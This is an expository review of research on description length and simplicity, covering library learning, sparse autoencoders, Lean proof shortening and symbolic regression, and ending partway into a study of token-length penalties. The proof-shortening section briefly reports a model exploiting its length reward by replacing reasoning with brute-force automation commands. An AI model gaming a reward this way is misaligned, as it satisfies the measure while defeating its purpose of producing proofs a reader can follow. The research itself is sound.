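A synthesis problem usually consists of example inputs and the outputs a program should produce from them. Many programs fit the examples, including one that just lists them, so the search prefers programs with short descriptions. For example, Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length*, chose logical rules by the length of a two-part code and measured how well the rules predicted new cases, which doesn't show whether the rules are easy to read.

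In *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, Correa, Griffiths and Daw searched for short programs that play a game with two slot machines, numbered 0 and 1. On each turn the player picks a machine, which pays out 1 or 0. A simple strategy is to stay with a machine after a win and switch after a loss. The search found a program that does this without any step for winning, staying or switching. On every turn it takes the list [0, 1], replaces the last machine's entry with its payout, and picks the machine with the larger entry, or machine 0 if they are tied.

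| Last machine | Payout | List after the replacement | Next machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | [1, 1] | 0 (stay) |
| 0 | 0 | [0, 1] | 1 (switch) |
| 1 | 1 | [0, 1] | 1 (stay) |
| 1 | 0 | [0, 0] | 0 (switch) |

In Correa and colleagues' language, the rule for choosing a machine takes five symbols, while a direct translation of "if the last machine paid out, pick it again, otherwise pick the other one" takes ten. They acknowledge that a more readable program might use such a condition, but their simplicity prior gave the five-symbol version, which uses a list, a higher probability.

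### When a definition pays for itself

The length of the readable version would matter less if the language had a word for the strategy. *Library learning* adds such words automatically. Given a collection of programs, a typical system works in rounds:

1. It looks for a fragment that occurs in several programs.
2. If the copies differ in places, it can leave gaps there for each program to fill in. *ReLay* (2026), a system for designing analog chips, either leaves a gap open or fills it with a value that at least three programs use there.
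3. It works out how much shorter the programs would be if a name replaced the fragment, and subtracts the length of the definition.
4. It adds the best definition to the library, rewrites the programs with the new name, and starts again. Later definitions can use earlier ones.

Suppose a set of text-editing programs often has to find vowels. In a language without a word for them, the expression is (or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u')))), which has nine symbols, not counting brackets. Defining "vowel" takes ten symbols, nine for the expression and one for the name, and each use then takes one symbol.

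| Uses | Written out each time | With a definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |

The definition makes up for its own length from the second use. Defining "consonant" as "not vowel" saves much less, only one symbol per use. That definition takes three symbols to state, so it shortens the total only from the fourth use.

A larger vocabulary also makes the codewords for existing symbols slightly longer. If the language has 30 symbols and all have codewords of equal length, each takes log2 30, or 4.907 bits, and 1,000 symbols of code take 4,907 bits. Defining "consonant" and using it five times reduces the code to 998 symbols, including the definition. But the language now has 31 symbols of 4.954 bits each, so the total rises to 4,944 bits. With codewords of equal length, a new word shortens the total only if it saves more bits than the longer codewords add.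 Giving common symbols shorter codewords would reduce this effect.

Whether a definition is worthwhile also depends on which programs the system considers together. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, point out that a fragment occurring once in each of two programs may justify a definition only when the programs are considered together. Combining programs can also change existing definitions. If one program has a routine for multiplying matrices and another has one for computing the length of a vector, the shortest joint library may define the second in terms of the first. A reader then has to understand matrix multiplication to follow the vector-length routine, which previously didn't depend on it.

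### DreamCoder, LILO and the value of names

DreamCoder, a system from 2021, alternated between solving tasks with its current library and searching the solutions for new routines to add. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamCoder took more than two months of processor time to learn a single subject area. Its libraries were not necessarily interpretable, because reading them required knowing both the subject and lambda calculus, the mathematical notation in which DreamCoder wrote its programs. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) introduced Stitch, a tool that finds shared fragments at least a thousand times faster and gives them names such as fn_42.

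A score based on symbol count doesn't reward clear names, since "vowel" and "fn_42" each count as one symbol. Grand and colleagues found that names did affect a language model's performance. Their system, LILO, used OpenAI's Codex model to write programs and Stitch to extract routines. After Stitch had shortened the example programs, Codex solved fewer tasks than it had without a library. The researchers suspected that the unnamed routines obfuscated the code, so they had another language model write a name and a short description for each routine from examples of its use. For example, fn_42 became "vowel_regex".

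The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs.

| Method | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex without a library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Codex with unnamed routines | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Codex with named and documented routines | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Codex without a library, plus a systematic search | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
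| Full LILO: named routines plus a systematic search | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

The unnamed routines reduced the success rate on text editing by about 23 percentage points. Names and descriptions recovered less than half of that loss, most of a small loss on the scene questions, and none of the loss on drawing. The full system did best, but its advantage over Codex with the same search is clear only for drawing, where results varied widely between runs.

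Shortening the programs therefore made them harder for this reader to use, and the routines' names carried information that the length measure did not count. Grand and colleagues say that the names also make the library more readable for people. Their evidence is their own inspection of the routines, which also turned up mistakes in the names and descriptions. Two routines for drawing polygons had names that mentioned looping, moving and rotating but not polygons. One description said that a length doubled, although it stayed constant. A person who trusted that description would understand the routine less well than someone who saw only the name "fn_34" and read the code.

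### Libraries for ordinary code

Later systems work in languages that programmers already know. *Leroy* (2024) extended Stitch's approach to Python, but its evaluation covered only compression and left readability for future work.

Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, measured length by surprisal instead of counting symbols. Their system, Librarian, asked a language model for eight ways to rewrite a group of three programs with shared routines. It discarded rewrites that failed more tests than the originals and kept the one with the lowest value of

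−log p(library) − Σ log p(program | library),

where the sum runs over the rewritten programs and a separate language model supplies the probabilities. The model sees the library first, so a routine that makes the later programs predictable lowers their length. Names count too. An unusual name adds bits, and a descriptive one can make the code around it easier to predict.

On collections of 30 solutions to programming contests, Librarian reduced the total surprisal by 47% and the number of tokens by 34%. Each library had about ten routines, and the programs called each routine five times on average. But 38% of the routines were used only once. In the vowel example, a definition that is used only once always adds length. Librarian can keep such a routine because it compares whole rewrites and does not check each routine separately.

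Kovačič and colleagues also had four judges compare 19 pairs of rewrites, each rewrite consisting of three programs and their library, and pick the better one in each pair. Surprisal matched their preferences best, and the token count was also a reasonable guide. The judges were among the paper's authors but did not know the scores. They were told to give the most weight to whether the routines could be reused elsewhere, and readability was one of several other considerations. The study is mild evidence that programmers prefer low-surprisal libraries, but it did not test whether the judges understood the code more quickly or accurately.

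People build libraries of their own when a task rewards it. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026), 60 people made a series of black-and-white patterns from a few basic shapes and operations, and could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later. As the patterns became more complicated, people still took about three to five steps per pattern, although the solutions grew longer when written out in basic operations.

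In one version of the experiment, groups of four consecutive patterns shared a hidden component. The helpers people saved compressed the full series better than those chosen by an algorithm that compressed only the patterns seen so far. Hernandez Cano and colleagues concluded that people choose helpers partly by anticipating future tasks. The optimal library for a fixed set of past programs may therefore differ from the one a person would want. Participants made these helpers themselves, which presumably made them easier to understand than machine-generated routines.

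### When a length penalty merges basic operations

The systems so far all start from operations that a designer chose. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a neural network invents the operations as well. In one experiment, the network saw pairs of images showing a grid before and after an object made one to three moves, each up, down, left or right. It never saw the intermediate positions, and some of the four moves never appeared alone in training. The network had to explain each pair with a sequence of symbols, and it learned what the symbols meant by reusing them across many pairs.

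After each symbol, the network produced an image of its result so far. The training program then chose the number of steps k with the lowest value of

w^k × (error after k steps),

and trained the network on the result at that step. The weight w sets the pressure on length. At w = 1 there is no penalty. At w = 1.2, adding a step is worthwhile only if it removes more than a sixth of the remaining error. At w = 0.8, the formula favours longer programs.

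The researchers tried all three weights with 36 available symbols, far more than the four the task needed. To test a program, they had the network infer it from one pair of images and apply it to a new starting image.

| Weight | Match between the symbols and the true moves | Success on new combinations | Success on longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (favours length) | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.748 |
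| 1.0 (no penalty) | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.930 |
| 1.2 (penalises length) | 0.213 | 0.160 | 0.169 |

Without a length penalty, the network found all four moves, including those it had never seen alone. With the penalty, it learned symbols for merged operations such as "left and down", which made its programs too short and nearly useless on new combinations. Baek and colleagues present their method as an application of MDL, but the only setting that penalised length performed worst in this comparison. Something other than the penalty led the network to find the basic moves, probably the need to reuse the same symbols across many examples.

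The penalty counts the steps in each program but not the size of the vocabulary. Ignoring the edges of the grid, 24 other cells can be reached in at most three moves. With a separate symbol for each, every program has one step instead of up to three. The merged vocabulary is much less attractive if we count bits instead. One symbol out of 24 takes 4.6 bits, while a basic move takes 2, so the merged symbol saves 1.4 bits on a three-move program and adds 2.6 to a one-move program. Twenty-four definitions would also take more room than four. A reward that counts only the length of each explanation will tend to favour a large vocabulary of specialised terms.

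Recovering the true moves also doesn't guarantee that people can read the programs. The symbols have no names, and Baek and colleagues caution that they may not match concepts people would recognise.

### Paying for a dictionary of features

Researchers who study neural networks face the same choice between a small vocabulary and a large one. A *sparse autoencoder* describes each of a model's activations as a sum of a few *features* from a dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as mathematical terminology. Researchers usually train these autoencoders to reproduce the activations with as few features as possible, which is easier with a larger dictionary. In the extreme case, the dictionary has a separate entry for every activation in the data, so each description uses only one feature but explains nothing.

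Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, in *Interpretability as Compression*, replace the count of active features with description length. They treat the autoencoder as a two-part code in which the sender transmits the dictionary once and a list of active features for every activation. With enough data, the length of the dictionary itself becomes negligible per activation. Its size still matters, because naming one feature out of D takes log2 D bits. If k features are active and each has a strength of B bits, a description takes at most about

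k × (B + log2 D) bits.

An existing autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at a time. Identifying the active features and giving each one's strength in 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers in the original activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. For a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, the reported figure is 13,993 bits, but this seems to multiply the bits for the strength by the bits for identifying the entry. Adding them gives 2,006 bits, which is still more than the autoencoder needs. The comparison is rough because the autoencoder loses some information and the other two methods do not.

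They also trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. Those with large dictionaries and few active features learned something close to whole digits, while those with small dictionaries learned tiny fragments. An intermediate size gave the shortest descriptions, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

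Description length also limits merged features. Suppose two features, A and B, are each active 10% of the time. Adding a third feature for "A and B together" always reduces the average number of active features, because it replaces two active features with one. Whether it saves bits depends on how often A and B coincide, as the table shows for invented frequencies.

| How often A and B coincide | Active features: separate, with merged feature | Bits: separate, with merged feature |
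|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (by chance) | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.938, 0.954 |
| 8% of the time | 0.20, 0.12 | 0.938, 0.685 |

The two descriptions are equally long when A and B occur together about 2.5% of the time, which is two and a half times the rate expected by chance. Each feature then appears with the other only about a quarter of the time, so minimising description length can favour merging features that are fairly loosely associated, even if people might not want a single word for the combination.

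The bits in this table come from encoding each feature separately, even when one would help predict another. Ayonrinde and colleagues require this because they do not think compression alone makes a description understandable. Their extra condition, *independent additivity*, is that the explanation of several features together is the sum of their separate explanations. "The big blue bouncy ball" meets the condition, since "blue" means the same whether or not the ball is big. A more complicated decoder could compress the activations further by letting the effect of one feature depend on others. But 25,000 features form more than 312 million pairs that could interact, and people can hold only a few concepts in mind at once. The condition allows some dependence, such as a "bird" feature that can be active only when "animal" is.

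Independent additivity rules out some of the shortest descriptions because they would be hard for a reader to understand. A library of routines has no such requirement, so the meaning of one routine can depend on a long chain of others. A reward for explanations could include a similar requirement, for example by testing whether a decoder can use a definition on its own. Independent additivity is a proposal about what helps people, and Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the resulting features mainly by how intuitive they looked.

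### Shortening formal proofs

Formal mathematics is a good setting for a length reward, because software can check that a shortened proof is still correct. In the language Lean, a proof is a program that the computer verifies. Human mathematicians maintain a large shared library of these proofs, mathlib, which provides a standard of comparison.

AI-written proofs make poor use of definitions by that standard. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how much shorter a proof could be if its author proved every repeated piece once and reused it. Proofs in mathlib achieved 73% of the possible saving, and those in 96 projects from OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics achieved 31%. The gap is narrower, at 86% against 55%, when proofs that call automated methods are left out. Intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13% of mathlib's. *Lean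 Census* (2026) similarly found that AI-written libraries have more of their text in declarations used only once, but it cautions that nobody has established whether such statistics match what reviewers mean by quality.

The mathlib figures suggest that human experts compress their work heavily, but less than they could. Maintainers also want proofs that are easy to extend and repair, so the figures do not isolate what helps a reader.

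Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten proofs. One version was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the fraction of the length it removed, or zero if the new proof was invalid. The strongest results came from a version that had learned from its own successful simplifications. The researchers applied it repeatedly, each time to the shortest valid proof so far. This shortened proofs of competition problems by an average of 87% on one benchmark and 57% on a harder one. It also shortened four long proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by about half.

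Gu and colleagues' measure of length ignores comments and line breaks and does not penalise long names, so the model gains nothing by removing these aids to the reader. But it does gain by replacing an argument with a short command that starts an automated search. Some of the shortened proofs therefore checked every case by brute force and ran much more slowly. When the researchers minimised computation instead, the slow proofs disappeared and the text was only slightly longer. They expect shorter proofs to be easier to understand, but their main experiments measured length, running time and usefulness as training data.

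A rich vocabulary can also include automated commands such as "grind", which tells Lean to look for a proof by itself and can replace a page of steps. *Par for the Proof* (2026) describes a program that tries to replace the last steps of an argument with the shortest command that works. The proof remains valid, but it loses coverage, in the sense used earlier, because the reader no longer sees why the result is true. Other forms of shortening keep the steps visible. *LeanPolish* (2026) merges nearly identical steps into one general statement if this saves more text than the statement adds, the same test as for "vowel". It also requires the general statement to depend on fewer local details than the originals.

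Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, argue against using length as the main goal because it can reward code golf. They also warn that counting separate lemmas (intermediate results) would reward pointless ones. Like a human editor, their system instead picks out fragments of a proof, designs more general lemmas from them, proves the lemmas and rewrites the original proof to use them. A language model then graded the result on structure, reuse, readability and other qualities, and compared it with the output of an existing tool for reorganising proofs.

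| Proofs | Method | Readability score | Words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 from the 2025 Putnam competition | existing tool | 3.99 | 8.3% |
| 12 from the 2025 Putnam competition | Proof-Refactor | 4.26 | 4.5% |
| 96 from earlier Putnam competitions | existing tool | 3.67 | 4.0% |
| 96 from earlier Putnam competitions | Proof-Refactor | 4.18 | 6.5% |

Proof-Refactor got higher readability scores on both sets, although it removed fewer words than the existing tool on one and more on the other. Fu and colleagues also had people review 28 of the problems with the same grading scheme. The language model's ratings matched the people's preferred version 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The model's scores therefore partly indicate what human reviewers prefer, but a difference of a few tenths of a point could easily reflect the model's bias.

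## How the search for scientific laws weighs length against accuracy

Unlike a proof, a formula for a set of measurements can be slightly wrong, so anyone looking for one has to decide how much accuracy an extra symbol must add to justify including it. *Symbolic regression* automates the search. Ordinary regression starts from a fixed formula, such as y = ax + b, and finds the best values of a and b, while symbolic regression looks for the formula too. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes the most common method, a genetic algorithm. It starts with random formulas, discards those that fit the data badly, makes new ones by altering the survivors or swapping parts between them, and repeats.

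Accuracy can't be the only goal, because a polynomial with enough terms passes exactly through any set of points but usually predicts new points badly.

### Reading the frontier

Most programs therefore keep the most accurate formula they find at each length, usually counted in symbols. Plotting error against length for these formulas gives the *length-error frontier*, or Pareto front. A steep drop in error suggests that the extra symbols capture a real pattern, while a long, nearly flat stretch suggests that they are fitting noise.

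Desmond gives an example with 100,000 noiseless points from an unknown function of x. An exhaustive search, which tries every formula up to a certain length, reached a sharp drop in error at seven symbols with the formula 0.3989 × 0.6065^(x²). Its constants are close to 1/√(2π) and 1/√e, which makes it the standard bell curve. Of five other programs, four never found it and one found only an 11-symbol version. A flat frontier, where longer formulas barely reduce the error, may therefore mean only that the search missed a better formula. Exhaustive search avoids this problem but is practical only up to about ten symbols.

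*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) also points out that a frontier doesn't determine which of its formulas to choose. A common rule is to pick the "elbow", where the steep drop in error ends. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, tested this rule on data that were the number 31 plus random noise. They ran PySR, a popular program, with its default settings, and it chose a formula more complicated than a constant every time. A constant is the shortest possible formula, so it lies at the end of the frontier and can never be the elbow.

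### How precision and data set the weight

The minimum description length principle replaces the elbow with a sum, because it measures both the formula and its errors in bits, as in the two-part code. Suppose the measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a formula misses a measurement by r, correcting it takes

r² / (2σ² ln 2) bits,

plus an amount that is the same for every formula. One bit of formula is therefore worth a squared error of about 1.39σ². If a reward subtracts λ per bit from a score based on the average squared error over N measurements, λ has to be 1.39σ²/N. The precision of the instrument and the amount of data fix the weight.

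The constants in a formula also take up bits. Quadrupling the number of measurements, N, halves the uncertainty in a constant, so one more binary digit is worth stating. This leads to the usual approximation of ½ log2 N bits per constant, which is one of the versions given in *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of the field.

For example, a one-metre pendulum takes about 2 seconds to swing back and forth, and slightly longer if it swings widely. The candidate formulas for this time, T, are T = a, which ignores the width of the swing, and T = a + b × θ × θ, where θ is the starting angle. If the starting angles are spread evenly up to 30 degrees, the first formula is typically wrong by 0.01 seconds even with perfect timing, while the second is almost exact. In a language of eight symbols at 3 bits each, the first formula takes 3 bits and the second takes 21.

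| Timing error | Measurements | Formula | Symbols | Constants | Misfit | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 100 | constant | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.1 s | 100 | with angle | 21 | 7 | 0 | 28 |
| 0.01 s | 100 | constant | 3 | 3 | 72 | 78 |
| 0.01 s | 100 | with angle | 21 | 7 | 0 | 28 |
| 0.1 s | 10,000 | constant | 3 | 7 | 72 | 82 |
| 0.1 s | 10,000 | with angle | 21 | 13 | 0 | 34 |

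With a stopwatch and 100 measurements, the constant gives the shorter total. Using a timer ten times as precise reverses the result, as does taking 100 times as many measurements with the stopwatch. The table leaves out the bits for the timing errors themselves, which are the same for both formulas. If σ is unknown, the program can estimate it from the remaining errors, and halving the average squared error then saves half a bit per measurement.

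Guimerà and Sales-Pardo derive the same kind of sum from Bayesian statistics, with a prior based on how often each operation occurs in a collection of mathematical formulas. Their program correctly chose a constant in every test where PySR did not. *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020) had already measured both parts in bits to cope better with noise, although it used the measurements to draw a frontier.

### Setting the weight by hand

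Other researchers still choose the weight themselves. In *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment*, Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026) trained a neural network called RASR to write formulas, using a version of the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for reasoning. For each data set, the network writes 128 formulas. The training program tunes their constants on part of the data and measures their fit on the rest. The reward is the fit minus the weight λ times the number of symbols, with both quantities rescaled relative to the other formulas in the group.

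The researchers write that λ, the weight of the length penalty, "has no single correct setting", because users differ in how much accuracy they would give up for a shorter formula. They trained three versions, with λ at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5, whose formulas averaged 27, 18 and 10 symbols on a standard benchmark. All three were on the frontier of accuracy and length among the methods compared. Training with even the lightest penalty shortened the formulas from an average of 37 symbols to 27 and made them more accurate.

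Minimizing description length identifies the formula that the data best support, given the coding scheme. But a person who has to read the formula may reasonably prefer a shorter one that fits less well.

### What survives noise

With enough noise, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, estimate the limit by asking when a constant would give a shorter total description than the truth:

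noise limit ≈ √( V × N / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N) ).

V is the variance of the true formula's values, k is its number of constants, and Δ is how much longer it is than the constant formula, in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). For the pendulum with 100 measurements, V is 0.01², k is 2 and Δ is 12.5, so the limit is a timing error of about 0.018 seconds. The true limit may be lower, because another wrong formula may be chosen at a smaller timing error. Well above the limit, choosing the wrong formula hardly affects predictions, since noise causes most of the error. Near the limit, several quite different formulas can have almost the same description length.

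Existing programs vary widely in how well they cope with noise. Otte and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the formula accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation in test data (an R² above 0.999), which does not require the exact formula. On one set of problems based on known laws, RASR solved 99.3% without noise and 65.0% with 10% noise. Operon, a leading genetic program, fell from 86.4% to 5.0%. *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) similarly found that PySR and another genetic program recovered almost no formulas once there was noise, while programs trained by reinforcement learning declined gradually. Exact recovery is difficult in any case. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition in which programs recovered exact formulas only at the two easier of four levels.

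### Short formulas that are probably wrong

Limited data can also make a well-supported law rank below a shorter formula. Desmond ran the exhaustive search on measurements of how fast the universe was expanding at different times in the past. In the standard theory, the square of the expansion rate is a constant plus a term proportional to (1 + z)³, where z is larger for earlier times. With 32 measurements from old galaxies, the best formula for this square was proportional to (1 + z)², and its description was about 10 bits shorter than the standard one's. Another 37 formulas beat the standard one.

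Desmond does not take this as evidence against the theory. The formulas behave similarly over the range of the data, so the shorter one ranks higher because of its length. They diverge further back in time, where one grows with the cube of 1 + z and the other with the square. In a similar study of galaxies, formulas with the wrong behaviour at low accelerations ranked higher even when the search was run on artificial data generated from a formula with the right behaviour.

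The search also produced a strange result for *inflation*, a brief period of extremely rapid expansion just after the Big Bang. The shortest description used exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) for the energy of the field φ that drove the expansion. This formula fits the few available measurements but is unlikely to follow from any sensible physical theory. Counting symbols does not discourage such nesting. For example, sin(sin(x + y)) has the same count as sin(x) + sin(y), although physicists meet the second kind of formula far more often.

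Desmond therefore replaced the symbol count with a prior, learned from published theories of inflation, that favours familiar combinations of symbols. The top-ranked formulas became more conventional, such as a(b + log(φ)²). As with surprisal for prose, familiarity shortens a description, which helps the reader but penalises new ideas.

### An audit of 252 discoveries

*Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge* (Mao and Zou, October 2026) used description length to check an automated discovery system. The system reads public scientific data, proposes formulas and keeps those that predict held-out data well enough. For each of the 252 formulas it had kept, Mao and Zou divided the number of bits needed to describe the data alone by the number needed to describe it with the formula, including the bits for the formula itself.

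A relation with a held-out R² of 0.9 compresses the data by a factor of only 1.06, and one with an R² of 0.99 by a factor of 1.15. If the errors have only a trillionth of the original variance, the factor is 8.7. Of the 252 discoveries, 216 (86%) did not compress the data, and Mao and Zou class them as statistical regularities. The eight with factors above 1.5 were all known laws or identities, including the law relating a planet's speed to its distance from the sun.

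The low compression factors depend heavily on the assumed recording precision. Mao and Zou assume that every measurement is recorded to a millionth of its standard deviation, which takes about 22 bits. An R² of 0.9 means the errors have a tenth of the original variance, which saves ½ log2 10, or 1.7 bits, per measurement at any fine recording precision. With 22-bit measurements, the factor is about 1.08 before counting the bits needed to state the formula. Recording the same data only to a tenth of a standard deviation would take 5.4 bits per measurement and raise the factor to 1.45. Over 1,000 measurements, the relation saves nearly 1,700 bits either way, far more than most formulas take to write down. A training reward should therefore use the number of bits saved, not the ratio.

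The figure of 86% also counts many near-duplicates. One template for damped oscillations accounts for 170 of the 252 discoveries, including at least 134 of the 216 that compressed nothing. The compression factor also depends on more than the law itself, since the same planetary law scored 4.62 for Mercury and 1.22 for Uranus. One of the eight top relations merely linked two measurements of the same quantity, which compresses the data well but explains nothing. The audit is good evidence that a test of prediction admits many weak relations, but weaker evidence that compression can pick out the laws.

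### Predicting better than chance without compressing

A theory can beat chance and still make the data longer to describe. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) gives an example from an experiment in which 96 people played a game in pairs. Each person wrote down one of eight possible plans, stating whether to cooperate when moving first and how to respond to cooperation and to betrayal. Under one theory, *Homo Moralis*, people weigh their own payoff against what they would get if everyone acted as they do. The theory allows three of the eight plans, and 53 people (55%) chose one of them. Three plans picked at random would cover 37.5% of people on average, so by the usual measure the theory beats chance by 17.7 percentage points.

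Without any theory, naming one of eight plans takes 3 bits. In Cueva's code, using the theory takes 1.86 bits per person because it allows several plans and has to provide for exceptions. Each exception takes another 3 bits, and 45% of people are exceptions, which adds 1.34 bits per person on average. The total is 3.20 bits, more than the 3 bits needed without the theory. Four of the five theories tested beat chance by the usual measure, but none compressed the data.

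A version of *Homo Moralis* that gave each plan a probability did much better, at 2.68 bits. It treated some exceptions as less surprising than others, while the original treated them all alike. An explanation that only separates possible answers from impossible ones can have the same weakness, which is a reason to score the decoder's probabilities instead of counting its correct guesses.

Cueva also shows that the number of constants is a poor measure of a theory's flexibility. Two theories of how people choose between gambles each have two constants, but one can fit a much wider range of behaviour, so its complexity penalty is 7.4 bits, compared with 2.7 for the other. When simulated data came from the less flexible theory, standard criteria that count constants identified it only 48% of the time, while description length did so 99% of the time.

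### What a formula gives without a derivation

A formula without a derivation can still make predictions and give theorists something to explain. In 1609, Kepler established that Mars moves in an ellipse, and Newton's mathematical theory followed in 1687. Planck's law of radiation also began partly as a fit to data, and quantum mechanics later explained it.

In *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) argue that researchers in this field tend to treat short formulas as interpretable by definition. They think a scientist also needs to understand the mechanism behind a formula, and they question whether a program can make new, interpretable discoveries when there is little prior knowledge to connect them to. The lack of a mechanism matters most outside the range of the data. In one task at the 2022 competition, programs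 received data for x between −15 and 15 and had to predict values up to 40. Most did badly, and none found the small sine wave in the true formula.

There is little evidence on whether experts understand the formulas. At the same competition, Maimuna Majumder, an infectious-disease expert, rated formulas for forecasting COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York. Majumder saw each formula, its accuracy and plots of its predictions, then gave it a score from 1 to 5 for the statement "I trust this model". The program with the best combined score for accuracy, simplicity and trust produced a fairly simple formula. However, the trust scores came from one person and could reflect good plots alone, and nobody tested whether Majumder could use or explain the formulas.

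A larger survey tested whether people could follow formulas. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 2,672 answers from 334 people, mostly through universities and social media. The questions asked for a formula's approximate output or its behaviour over a range. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence and fitted this rule to the result:

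score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (symbols) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (operations other than arithmetic) − 4.5 × (such operations applied directly to one another).

By this rule, sin(cos(√x)) scores about 58 with four symbols, while sin(x) + cos(x) × √x scores about 65 with eight. De Franca and colleagues make the same point about nested and flat formulas. The rule explains only about half the variation in the scores, but it suggests that nesting matters far more than length. An earlier, smaller study, *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012), also found that people rated nested expressions as harder and that a few compact blocks made an expression easier.

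### Setting the weight for written reasoning

Written reasoning has no measurement error to determine how to weigh length against accuracy. If the target is an answer and the decoder gives it a probability, both parts of the reward are already in bits, but two of the quantities that scientists take from the data now depend on the trainer's decisions. The first is N, which a physicist can find by counting measurements, while a trainer has to guess how many cases an explanation will serve. The second is precision, which corresponds to the choice of decoder, because the same explanation can save more bits for a weaker decoder.

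The problem is more obvious when the target is a network's internal activation, because no measuring instrument determines the width of the bell curve that a squared-error reward assumes for the errors. Halving that width makes the same reduction in squared error worth four times as many bits.

One practical lesson from symbolic regression is to train at several values of λ and compare the results, as Otte and colleagues did. A single value could easily be too high, as in the experiment where a length penalty merged basic moves into specialised symbols. Another lesson is to measure the reward on cases the model did not use to write the explanation, since a long explanation can fit past cases as a polynomial fits points. More data cannot correct a badly chosen λ as easily here as in physics. With enough measurements, length hardly affects which formula is chosen, but asking a model the same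 question again does not give its explanation any new cases to cover.

Trainers could also replace length with a measure of what people find difficult. Virgolin and colleagues used their rule in place of symbol count in a search on 13 data sets. At the same point in the trade-off, the resulting formulas were at least as accurate as those from the ordinary search. The researchers judged them easier to interpret but did not test them on people.

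## What happens to a model's writing when it is trained to be brief

Nearly all the direct evidence on training models to be brief comes from experiments that penalise the number of tokens. A token penalty is only part of a description-length reward, but these experiments show how penalising length affects a model's writing when nothing else in the reward favours readability.

### Harder sentences in current models

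In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) examined the writing of 14 models for features that earlier experiments had linked to reading difficulty. Many of these features also save words, as the examples from the models in the table show.

| Feature | Example | A longer way to put it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | the job that you hate |
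| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The conversation keeps coming back to the same point |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | something that generates soundtracks for horror movies |
| Rare word pairs | "verified red" | checked, and found to fail |

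They also measured how predictable the wording was and the distance between related words, such as a subject and its verb. Twelve of the 14 models chatted with a simulated user on ten topics, nine models fixed bugs in five software projects, and all of them wrote essays on topics set for American school students.

The researchers compared this writing with human text and with paraphrases of itself, which they made by machine-translating each sentence into Japanese and back. This should change the wording but keep the meaning, so a feature that is rarer in the paraphrases probably came from the way the model writes rather than from the subject.

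Almost all the recent models' writing had more nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects, rare word pairs and relative clauses without "that" than paraphrases of it did. Translation programs favour common wording, so translating any text would produce some of this difference. But translation changed the writing of the Llama models and the base version of Olmo, another open model, much less. The effects were larger in the version of Olmo trained to follow instructions than in the base version, and larger still in the version trained to reason.

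The comparison with people rests on less evidence. All nine of the most capable models used lifeless subjects and rare word combinations more often than people did, but the only human text available for these features was the student essays. The survey also counted features without testing any readers, and it covered only the models' replies, not their chains of thought.

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code favours dense writing, because it rewards correct results whether or not anyone understands the writing. The survey cannot confirm this, since the companies behind the leading models publish too little about their training. It does show that the trend can reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower on difficulty than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

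### A length penalty changes grammar

To test the suspected cause directly, Clark and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Each event had at least two correct sentences, and one was usually a token shorter than the other, as with "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". The reward was 1 for a correct, properly formatted sentence and 0 otherwise, minus λ for each token.

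Some runs also included a tie to the original model, a penalty of strength β for drifting away from its word probabilities. With the tie, the ideal result of training follows a simple formula:

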